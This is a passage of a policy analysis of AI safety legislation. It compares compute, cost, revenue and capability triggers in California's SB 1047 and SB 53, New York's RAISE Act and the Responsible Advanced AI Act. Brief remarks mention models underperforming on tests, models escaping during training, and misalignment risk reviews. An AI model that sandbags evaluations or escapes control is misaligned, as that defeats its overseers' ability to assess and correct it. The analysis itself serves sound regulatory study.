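| H100, completed rentals, $2.74 | 1.5 × 10^14 | 185 million | $507 million |
| B200, September price, $6.75 | 7.9 × 10^14 | 35 million | $238 million |

At these prices, every run above 10^26 operations also costs well over $100 million, so the dollar condition excludes no run that meets the compute threshold. To change that with H100s at $2.74 an hour, a developer would have to reach about 76 percent of rated speed, more than twice the top of Epoch's range. At 35 percent of rated speed, the price would have to fall below $1.26 an hour.

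The dollar condition would have mattered more if the agency had tried to lower the compute threshold. At $2.74 an hour, $100 million rents enough H100 time for between 2 × 10^25 and 4.6 × 10^25 operations, depending on the speed achieved. Lowering the compute threshold below that range would not have covered any more models. Pretraining DeepSeek's V4-Pro on rented H100s would cost between $21 million and $49 million. The bill required the agency to set thresholds that cover models posing significant risk, but the agency could not have covered a model like V4-Pro without new legislation, however dangerous it turned out to be.

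Computing tends to get cheaper over time because new chips do more operations per dollar of rent. A fixed sum therefore buys more operations every year, and eventually the dollar condition becomes stricter than the compute condition. From then on, each fall in price raises the effective threshold in operations without anyone deciding to raise it. The inflation adjustment would also have raised it, since consumer prices usually go up. Better algorithms weaken both compute and cost thresholds, and cheaper hardware weakens cost thresholds further.

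The decline has not been steady, though. Ornn's H100 price rose about 22 percent in the month to early September, from $2.69 to $3.28, because buyers who could not get newer chips turned to older ones. By late November, sellers had unsold capacity and rental rates were falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. Because SB 1047 used the price at the start of training, if two companies had started training identical models a month apart, one's training cost under the bill could have been more than a fifth higher than the other's.

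### What the dollar figure was for

Supporters of SB 1047 defended its $100 million threshold as a limit on whom the bill would burden, and no one defended it as a measure of danger. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, describes the threshold as a way to exclude models developed by small companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that the bill's requirements were "not onerous" because they applied only to models costing over $100 million in computing power, and it stressed that only the Legislature could change the figure. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, made the same argument to the press, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter, put the bill's two dollar figures near the top of his *Guide to SB 1047* as the one thing a reader should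 know.

This explains why the agency could change only the compute figures. Start-ups had reason to fear that officials would lower a compute threshold year by year until it covered smaller companies. Fixing the dollar figure protected developers from this, but it also meant the agency could not lower the figure if evidence later showed that cheaper models were dangerous.

The dollar figure made the bill's coverage of fine-tuning sound broader than it was. Wiener spoke of companies that spend $10 million fine-tuning a model, but such a company would usually have been far below the compute threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. That much compute costs about $65 million at $2.74 an hour and 35 percent of rated speed. It costs at least $114 million if the fine-tuning is reinforcement learning, for which Epoch estimates an achieved speed of 5 to 20 percent.

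The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, all business groups, still opposed the bill in June 2024, when it already included the $100 million condition. Part of the reason may be that the condition depends on the cost of one model, while the worry is about the size of the company. A large company that trains a model for $90 million is exempt, while a start-up that has raised $150 million and spends $110 million on a single training run has all the duties if the run also passes the compute threshold.

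SB 1047 also defined cost narrowly, counting only the computing that trained the model. It excluded salaries, data licences, small experiments and abandoned runs, which together can exceed the price of the successful run. If a company spent $60 million on a failed run and $95 million on a successful one, its cost under the bill would be $95 million. Leaving out these expenses is a serious omission if the aim is to sort companies by size. It matters less for judging the model, because a failed run adds little to the successful model beyond what the engineers learned from it.

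SB 1047 also based its maximum fines on cost. The June version allowed the Attorney General to seek up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. The final version kept the percentages but applied them to the market price of the training compute. For a model costing $217 million, the maximum would be about $22 million for a first violation and $65 million for a later one. Developers therefore had two reasons to favour a low estimate, because it could keep the model out of scope and would limit the fine if the model was still covered.

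### How a developer and a regulator could disagree

Training cost is easier to estimate than a count of operations because the developer needs only the number of chips, the hours they ran and a price. It makes no difference whether the chips repeated some operations to save memory, because the company pays for the time either way. A cloud provider can also check the hours without knowing how fast its customer's software ran. SB 1047 would have made use of this by requiring operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer using enough capacity to train a covered model intended to do so.

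The price is harder to agree on. "Average market price" could mean the average of completed rentals or of advertised offers, and in October 2026 these were $2.74 and $3.53 for the same chip. A run that costs $85 million at the lower price costs about $110 million at the higher one. EconoTimes warns that the two measures use different data and are not directly comparable, and a company and the Attorney General could have argued over this in court. Large customers also sign multi-year contracts at prices that both measures may miss, and the bill did not specify whether to include those prices in the average.

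A developer that trains on its own chips has to find a rental price for them. This rule gives two identical runs the same legal cost whether the company rents its chips or bought them years ago, and it removes the temptation to lower the figure through accounting. It works well for Nvidia chips, which many providers rent out. A chip that a company designs for its own data centres and never rents to anyone has no market price, so the developer would have to pick a comparable chip. That choice can determine whether a run crosses the cost threshold. A run of 35 million B200 hours costs $238 million at the B200's price and $97 million at the H100's October price.

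The phrase "reasonably assessed" would have protected a developer that made any of these choices in good faith, and the Attorney General would probably have had to show that the estimate was unreasonable, not just low. The developer also had to make the estimate early, because some duties began before training, when the compute price was fixed but the hours could only be forecast. If a run budgeted at $92 million had gone 10 percent over, it would have ended at about $101 million, and its developer would have missed duties due months earlier.

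### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a trigger close to SB 1047's. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. That cost includes only the "final training run", calculated at average published prices for cloud computing in the United States. An earlier State Senate print had included all compute used in training a model.

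The narrower wording clearly excludes abandoned runs but, like SB 1047, does not specify whether the total includes reinforcement learning after pretraining. The word "published" may favour the advertised price, which would cover slightly more models, although an index of completed rentals is also published.

The duties applied to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. Any developer that had trained an ordinary frontier model already met the spending condition, because such a model by definition cost more than $100 million in compute. The condition mattered only for a company whose frontier models were all distilled, because the act also covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. A company that distilled a competitor's model for $20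 million would have had no duties until its total spending on such models passed $100 million. In practice, the distillation clause would mostly have covered the smaller models of companies that were already large developers.

Universities doing academic research were exempt. A company that sold all its rights in a frontier model passed its duties to the buyer, even if the buyer had spent nothing on training.

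RAISE's distillation clause also depended on capability, because the act's definition required the student to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to those of its teacher. A student that fell well short of its teacher was therefore not legally a distilled model, however much the developer had spent on it. The $5 million figure can be checked against invoices, but comparing capabilities requires testing the models. This apparent cost trigger therefore could not have worked without some form of capability evaluation.

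The governor signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the Legislature would amend it in the next session, a common New York practice known as a chapter amendment. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed and replaced the article. The new article defines a frontier model as SB 53 does, with the same counting clause, and the definition does not depend on training cost. The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that SB 53 uses the same threshold. The amendment also reduced the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and delayed enforcement until January 2027.

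California had made the same change in its own legislation. When SB 53 was before the Assembly, the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue threshold to the compute threshold, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The cost condition in SB 1047 had the same purpose, but revenue serves it more directly because it describes the company. Accountants also already calculate revenue every year, without having to estimate what a chip would have rented for.

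A revenue threshold can miss developers that spend heavily on training. A laboratory with rich investors and no product can spend $300 million on a training run and report almost no revenue. RAISE as passed treated such a laboratory as a large developer, but the amended act only requires it to publish a short report with each model and report serious incidents. (The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers count AI spending as well as revenue.) The amended RAISE Act also puts a company with billions in revenue in the heavier tier if it trains a model above 10^26 operations for $90 million, while the original version would not have covered that company.

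The amendment also removed the distillation clause. If a large developer distilled its own frontier model into a smaller one using 3 × 10^24 operations, the training would cost about $6.5 million at $2.74 an hour and 35 percent of rated speed. Under the text passed in June, the smaller model would have counted as a frontier model if its abilities were close to the original's. At $2 an hour, the training would have cost $4.8 million, too little to qualify. The amended act excludes the smaller model whatever its training cost, because it used far fewer than 10^26 operations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* concludes that both versions cover the most advanced developers. That is right for the largest companies, whose flagship models meet all of these conditions, but the two versions treat well-funded newcomers and small distilled models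 differently.

### Newsom's veto and the reply

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, and his explanation centred on the bill's trigger. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the key question was whether to regulate models by the cost and number of computations needed to develop them or to evaluate "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

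One complaint about the compute trigger is that it misses dangerous models, and another is that it catches harmless uses. Because a model had to meet both the compute and cost conditions, adding the cost test could only remove models from scope. This made the first problem worse, since a low training cost doesn't make a model safer, and eased the second only for the cheapest models above 10^26 operations.

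V4-Pro, which would have cost well under $100 million, gives the first complaint some support, but it is a general-purpose model, not the small, specialised kind Newsom had in mind. The complaint about high-risk settings is weaker, because the harms SB 1047 addressed, such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure, depend on what a model can do for a malicious user. That user may be working at home and not in a sensitive setting such as a hospital or bank.

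Supporters replied that the veto message misdescribed what the bill required. Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that most of the safeguards amounted to having a safety policy, publishing it and following it. Wiener said the veto left companies building a powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive.

SB 1047 also required developers to evaluate the actual risks of models above its threshold, which answers the charge that it regulated by size alone. The threshold decided only who had to look for danger. Before releasing a covered model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable. This answer is only partial for harmless large models, because developers needed a shutdown capability, security measures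 and a written protocol before there was a model to test. It does not cover small models, which the bill left unexamined.

Newsom did not explain how a law would identify the dangerous small models. A law based on evaluation needs a rule for which models to test, and testing all of them would cover the start-ups that the $100 million threshold was meant to protect. He announced that several academics, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, would analyse leading models' risks and capabilities. A year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by compute and adds a company revenue test for its heavier duties. SB 53 leaves out specialised models of any size, so it is further than SB 1047 from covering the small models in his veto message. The duties in SB 53 are much lighter, which suggests that Newsom objected to what SB 1047 required as much as to whom it covered.

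## Evaluated capability as a trigger

In his veto message, Newsom asked for a law that judges a system by its actual risks. An earlier draft of SB 1047 came closer to that than the text he vetoed. Under the draft of 16 April 2024, published by the California Legislature, the developer of a model above 10^26 operations could avoid most of the bill's duties by determining that the model had no "hazardous capability". Compute determined which models had to be examined, and the examination then determined their tier. Legislators deleted this exemption two months later. The draft is still a useful example of a capability trigger because it had to cover every step between a dangerous capability and a legal tier.

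### From a named harm to a signed classification

A capability trigger depends on which harms a model could cause or help cause. The April draft listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage, and damage on the same scale by a model acting on its own in ways that would be crimes for a person. It also covered other threats of comparable severity. Evaluators can design tests for weapons or cyberattacks but not for threats the law doesn't name, so a developer could never be sure it had tested for everything. An ability counted as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", so the legal question was how much the model added to what a criminal could do anyway.

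Evaluators can't test for this by causing the real harm, so they need a stand-in. For cyberattacks, a common one is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a range called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose design went through a security review and in which the builders planted no route for an attacker. A model that gets through has done something close to a real intrusion. But the network had no active defenders, and breaking into one company falls far short of doing $500 million of damage to a power grid.

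The evaluator then has to decide which result counts. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an older AISI range, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network. According to AISI, it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The model would meet a threshold of one success but not a threshold of success in half the attempts. One success is the better rule for this harm because an attacker can try again, but it makes the classification depend on how often the evaluator tries. If a model succeeds 30 percent of the time, three attempts will all fail about a third of the time.

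Elicitation raises the same problem in another form. AISI plotted the average number of steps each model completed against the tokens it had used, up to 100 million, so each model has a curve rather than a single score. A statute would have to pick a point on that curve, but a criminal or a foreign intelligence service could use more tokens. The April draft, by contrast, counted an ability even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate it. That is sensible for a model whose weights somebody might steal or publish. However, the draft's definition of a modification included any amount of additional training. With enough of it, almost any large model could learn almost anything, so on a literal reading hardly any model could have passed.

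The draft also required a developer to exclude the possibility that the model "may come close to possessing" a hazardous capability, allowing for "a reasonable margin for safety". A margin makes sense because tests show only the abilities that evaluators managed to elicit, and because relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations. But there is no common unit for measuring the margin. Ten points on an exam are not comparable to ten points on a cyber range, and the draft left the size of the margin to what a court would find reasonable.

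Finally, someone has to certify the result. Under the April draft, the developer certified its own model under penalty of perjury and gave the basis for its conclusion. Perjury covers only statements that the signer knows to be false, so a developer that tested badly but reported honestly would not have committed it. Brookings counted the meaning of perjury among the four points that opponents of the bill misrepresented most seriously. Senator Wiener dropped the clause anyway. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, certifications became "statements of compliance", which developers would send to the Attorney General.

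### Benchmarks, controlled studies and expert judgement

A benchmark cut-off, a fixed score on a published test, is the easiest capability finding to write into law. SB 1047's early drafts used one to decide which models the bill covered. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations was still covered if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well, on commonly used benchmarks, as a model trained with more than that "in 2024". The clause would probably have covered DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which both California laws miss. The Responsible Advanced AI Act also uses benchmarks for its upper tiers.

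In its analysis of *SB 1047* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee asked who would decide which benchmarks counted as common, which the bill did not specify. A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained of "little to no certainty" and predicted that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year. A more basic problem was that the model used as the yardstick did not yet exist, since the largest models so far had probably used about 10^25 operations, as Wiener told the committee. A developer would have had to guess that model's scores and whether its own planned model would match them. In June 2024 Wiener removed the clause and added the $100 million cost condition. Mowshowitz pointed out that the law would now weaken over time instead of growing stronger, because better algorithms would no longer bring smaller models into scope.

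A controlled study is closer to the legal question. Evaluators randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give one of them the model, and compare how both perform on the same task. The difference estimates what the model adds, which is what "significantly more difficult" refers to. The result depends on what the other group can use. The April draft made the comparison with a person who had no covered model. The June version allowed that person covered models already classed as harmless, which Mowshowitz thought a great improvement, since the earlier comparison could have become absurd as ordinary tools got better. A control group with a strong but harmless assistant will do better than one with only a search engine, which makes the new model's measured effect smaller, so two honest studies with different control groups could put the same model in different tiers.

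These studies also need many participants. If 5 percent of novices can complete a hazardous laboratory step unaided and 15 percent can with the model's help, a study needs about 140 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With 30 in each, it might well end with 2 successes against 5, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. The developer could then truthfully report that it had found no significant effect. A law that treated this as proof of safety would give developers a reason to run small studies. Large ones take months to organise, and by then the developer may be selling a newer model.

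In practice, the highest classifications of 2026 came from experts weighing several kinds of evidence. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and it strengthened its safeguards accordingly. According to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the evidence at release was a perfect score on the public ExploitBench benchmark and exploitable flaws that the model found by itself in browsers and operating systems.

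AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) then added outside evidence, reporting that both models solved the range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs at 12, and AISI gives the model's median cost as $168. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. The conditions favoured the models, because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody defended the network, and a setup error gave them extra starting access. Still, a company and a government body reached the same classification from largely separate evidence, which makes about as strong a case for a capability trigger as there is.

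Neither of them could have reached the rating by reading off a number, because OpenAI's definition depends on words such as "many", "hardened" and "critical". A simulated company network is also much more relevant to the clause about planning and carrying out attacks than to the one about real-world systems. No statute attached duties to the rating, but if one had attached expensive duties, OpenAI's lawyers would have had good reason to read those words narrowly, and a regulator would have had to argue with them about what counts as "many".

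### Which test, and for how long

The choice of test can decide the tier even when everyone accepts the results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on several sets of hacking tasks, including FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out an entire attack. The table shows these results alongside AISI's.

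| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | none solved | none solved |
| CyScenarioBench, average | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy range (AISI) | never solved | solved in every completed run |

A threshold of one elite challenge solved would have put GPT-6 Astra in the lower tier, while a threshold based on Zero Energy would have put it in the upper tier. A 50 percent threshold would have worked on CyScenarioBench but not on FrontierCyber's hard tasks. Difficulty labels are also an unreliable scale. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, which suggests that difficulty for people is only loosely related to difficulty for models.

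A fixed score can also become outdated quickly. When Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. FrontierMath doesn't test a dangerous capability, but ExploitBench does, and GPT-6 Astra's perfect score there means that test can't distinguish it from a more capable model either.

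How quickly a score threshold becomes outdated depends on its purpose. If legislators chose it to identify frontier models, it fails as soon as ordinary models pass it. If they chose it because models above it are dangerous, it still works when many models pass it, since a model that can break into a power grid is dangerous however many others can do the same. A danger threshold becomes outdated more slowly, when defenders patch their systems or the test questions leak into training data. But once the best models score near the maximum on a test, that test can no longer support a higher tier, and a law with several tiers needs more than one threshold.

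Cyber ability has moved at a similar pace. AISI measures it partly by "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete on its own with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months at 80 percent reliability, and newer models then exceeded that pace too. Over the two years that the FRONTIER Act allows between reviews of its thresholds, doubling every 8 months multiplies the task length by 8, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 34. An agency that set a capability threshold using the November estimate would have been badly wrong within three months, with no reason to know it.

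### Scores that a developer can move

Capability tests can detect differences between models that a compute count would hardly show. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). A cut-off at 85 percent would put the two versions of the model in different tiers. Any compute threshold would almost certainly put them in the same tier, because leaving out a small part of the data changes the number of training operations very little.

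The previous Kimi model scored 33 percent. The new one would have gained 57.5 points without the filter and gained 48 with it, so the filter removed about a sixth of the improvement. This fits AISI's view, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, that attack skills increasingly come as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Filtering data is unlikely to keep such a model out of a tier unless the cut-off falls between its scores with and without the filter.

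Moonshot published the model's weights in November 2026, so anyone can now fine-tune it on the missing material. Whether the lower score is a real reduction in danger depends on how much of the lost ability fine-tuning can restore, and how much that costs. SB 1047 counted abilities that outside experts could bring out, which was the right kind of rule for this case, even though it set no limit. A law that tested the model only as released would rely on the 81 percent figure without accounting for what fine-tuning could restore.

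Moonshot was open about what it had done, and its reason was to limit misuse. A legal tier would give developers a financial reason to get low scores. Companies usually have a financial reason to get high ones, which can affect the tests they choose, as DeepSeek's flattering selection of benchmarks for V4-Pro showed. If a low score removed expensive duties, a developer could choose tests that its model does badly on or spend less on elicitation, without falsifying anything. A model can also perform worse in a test than in real use, for reasons its evaluators may not notice.

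### Proving that an ability is absent

One successful attack shows that a model can attack, but failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it can't. If a model fails all ten independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, and that limit applies only to the test and budget used. A law that depends on whether a model is dangerous is therefore easier to apply to models that plainly are.

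The effect of a capability trigger depends heavily on how it treats unclear evidence. OpenAI tightened its safeguards because it could not rule out the "Critical" level. The April draft of SB 1047 also resolved doubt in favor of stricter treatment, since a covered model kept the full duties unless its developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. This is a rebuttable presumption, a classification that holds unless the developer shows it to be wrong. If the developer has to prove that a capability is absent, weak tests leave the model in the upper tier and the developer pays for better ones, whereas weak tests benefit the developer if the regulator has to prove that the capability is present. Even under the presumption, the developer still has an interest in a low score, and someone has to decide when a negative result is good enough.

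Two reviews by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, show how hard that decision is. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

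A finding based on a model's limited ability does not cover more able models, so each of those would need a new finding. Jurkovic and colleagues also based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, described their work as relatively lightweight, and had agreed that Anthropic could veto or redact it. Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers changed no conclusions, but a court would probably want more from the only outside check on a company's classification.

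For a second review, published in November, Anthropic gave METR much more information, including extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. This difference matters less in a voluntary policy than in a statute with a tier that begins at the threshold, where it decides whether the duties apply, and even the evaluators with the best access could only call the crossing plausible.

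Anthropic also reports that it had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. Adjusting thresholds as knowledge improves is reasonable, but it means a model's class can change even if the model does not. This matters for a law like SB 53 that lets developers write their own thresholds.

### SB 1047's limited duty exemption

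SB 1047 originally called its exemption a "positive safety determination". The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee heard on 2 April 2024 required every developer of a covered model to work out, before training, whether it could make one. Two weeks later an amendment renamed it the "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. Wiener's explanation of the 10^26 threshold fits this design. He told the committee that current models showed warning signs but no hazardous capabilities, and that nobody could rule out such capabilities in the next generation without testing.

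A developer could claim the exemption before training by comparing the planned model with a reference model. The planned model had to have no greater general capability and had to score lower on every relevant benchmark. The reference could be a model outside the bill that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities, or a covered model that already had an exemption. Only the company with the strongest harmless model would have had to make its case from scratch, and developers of weaker models could have relied on that case. This would have saved them a good deal of work, but a mistake in the first exemption would have carried over to all the later ones.

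The word "every" was also too strict. Two roughly comparable models, such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash, may each lead on some benchmarks, in which case neither could have relied on the other's exemption.

The other way was to test the finished model. Before training, the developer had to write a safety protocol that specified the tests and the passing results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. If the trained model passed, the developer certified the exemption and sent its methods and results to a new Frontier Model Division in the state government. Fixing the tests in advance was a good safeguard against choosing them afterwards to suit the result, although the developer still chose them.

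The draft also excused a developer's good-faith error before training if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the full duties. An exemption was invalid if the developer had ignored a reasonably foreseeable risk or a weakness in its tests. A weakness counted as foreseeable if a comparable developer or one of several expert bodies had identified it by the time of release. The draft did not require that finding to be published, so a company could in theory have lost its exemption over a flaw that a competitor had found and kept secret.

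The early June text no longer required developers to exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability, only to give "reasonable assurance" against it, and specified that this did not mean certainty. On 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption. The committee objected that developers certified themselves and so escaped all the later requirements, and it found it confusing that they were to judge a model before it existed. It quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which saw a "perpetual catch-22" in which a developer could not test a model without training it, or train it without first determining that it was safe. The committee added that the bill treated models above the compute threshold as inherently risky, so exempting some of them made little sense.

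A developer that could not claim the exemption in advance could still train its model with security measures, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol in place, and claim the exemption after testing, so the text did not really contain the catch-22. The committee's argument from inherent risk is also hard to reconcile with its remark, in the same analysis, that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless". The committee responded to that possibility by letting the Frontier Model Division change the compute thresholds from 2027.

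The complaint about self-certification was much stronger, since a company that gains near-total freedom by judging its own model harmless has an obvious conflict of interest. But the committee could have kept the exemptions and had them checked by the accredited outside auditors from whom, under the same set of amendments, developers had to obtain certificates from 2028.

The committee also replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" throughout, and dropped the comparison with what a person could do without the model. It thought that, under that comparison, the bill might not cover a robot that stabbed people, because its maker could as easily have stabbed them with a knife. The new text instead excluded only harm from information that was publicly accessible anyway. The committee admitted that this was imperfect, partly because information found online might have come from another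 advanced AI.

Without the exemption, the bill had no way to correct the compute threshold for individual models. Mowshowitz thought the exemption had done "an excellent job" with false positives, the harmless models that the threshold caught. The developer of a very large weather model could have moved it out of the upper tier by showing that it had no relevant abilities. Under the new text, the developer would have had to maintain a shutdown capability and a safety protocol and submit a yearly certification for as long as anyone used the model commercially. The Frontier Model Division could exempt the model only by raising the threshold, which would also exempt any dangerous models of that size. Developers still had to test their models, but a good result no longer changed a model's tier.

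## The Responsible Advanced AI Act: compute below, benchmarks above

Under the Responsible Advanced AI Act, a model bill, compute puts an AI model into a tier with light duties, and a high benchmark score then moves it up into a tier with heavy ones. SB 1047 used test results in the opposite direction, letting a developer avoid the heavy duties based on them, until the California committee removed that exemption.

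When it launched in 2023, the Center for AI Policy proposed a federal authority to monitor AI hardware and license frontier development. In March 2024 it posted a draft law, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), as a counterpart to one part of an action plan by the company Gladstone AI. A formal release, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), followed on 9 April. The Center's *Model Legislation* page (2024) invited congressional offices to use all or part of the text. The bill would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The President would appoint its Administrator, subject to Senate confirmation. The description below of how the bill works relies mostly on Zvi Mowshowitz's clause-by-clause reading in *RTFB*.

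### The four tiers

The bill describes each tier by what a system can do, and gives the two lower tiers a compute figure as a starting rule.

| Tier | Description | Initial trigger | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-concern (Tier 1) | No ability likely to pose a major security risk | Under 10^24 operations in the final training run | None |
| Medium-concern (Tier 2) | A small chance of acquiring such an ability | 10^24 operations or more, and no higher criterion met | A registered training plan and monthly tests |
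| High-concern (Tier 3) | Has such an ability, or is at or very near the frontier | 80 percent on any listed benchmark, in Mowshowitz's account | Separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment |
| Extremely high-concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | None yet | Deployment requirements, which the agency must set within 30 months |

The bill puts the word "initially" before each compute figure. It uses 10^24 as a stand-in for the capability description, and the agency could replace that figure once it knew more.

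The phrase "final training run" could be read to exclude earlier training. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^22 more. On a literal reading, the new system's final training run used only 10^22 operations, which puts it in Tier 1. A developer that finishes its own model with a separate stage of reinforcement learning could make a similar argument. The agency would probably reject both arguments, but it would need a counting rule like the one in SB 53 to have a clear basis for doing so.

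Compute alone does not appear to put a system in Tier 3, because the definition Mowshowitz quotes sets no compute threshold. It covers systems with a dangerous ability and systems whose abilities are "at or very near the frontier of AI development", because the latter pose threats that nobody fully understands yet. A very large run would usually produce a system near the frontier, but one that fell short of it would stay in Tier 2 however much compute it used. For a model like Grok 4, whose ability did not match its record compute, the agency would have had to decide whether it was "very near" the frontier.

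The 80 percent figure could mean a score of 80 percent, or 80 percent of some higher score at which Tier 3 begins. Mowshowitz writes that a developer must report and stop training on "hitting" 80 percent on any listed benchmark because the system is then high-concern, which fits the first reading. Under the second, reaching the figure would serve as an early warning and would not by itself change the system's tier.

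### One model from registration to a hearing

Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model with 6 × 10^24 operations on 2,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second. The run will take 87 days and cost about $11 million at $2.74 per chip-hour. The model starts in Tier 2 because its planned training compute exceeds 10^24 operations.

The company then registers its plan, which must state who is training the model, the most compute the training will use, where it will happen, the model's purpose, and the model's final scores on benchmarks the agency selects. The model doesn't exist yet, so these scores can only be forecasts, and Mowshowitz found it odd to ask for them. Suppose the company forecasts 70 percent on its best benchmark.

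After 30 days the model has had about 2 × 10^24 operations of training and scores 66 percent, so training continues. After 60 days it scores 81 percent, and the company must stop training and report. The test result alone has moved the model into Tier 3, without any official having to judge whether it is dangerous.

The company now needs a hardware permit for this particular set of chips, a training permit for the remaining 27 days, and a permit to possess the weights already on its machines. A panel of three judges decides each application. The agency picks them at random from its own staff of "AI Judges", who are human officials. Private technical evaluators advise the panel, which has 60 days to rule.

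The judges score the application against rubrics, which are lists of considerations that the agency must turn into a scoring system. For hardware, the rubrics cover checks on customers' identities and protection against hacking and theft. For training, the applicant describes the most advanced abilities it intends the model to have and explains why they are safe. The applicant also needs a theory that predicts how the model's abilities will develop, a plan to stop if they develop differently, and protection against the model escaping during training.

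One general scoring factor is the applicant's "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities". The company in the example forecast a score of 70 percent, but its model scored 81 percent with a third of the training run left, so the result that moved the model up a tier also counts against the company's application. A developer that expects to reach Tier 3 would do better to forecast high.

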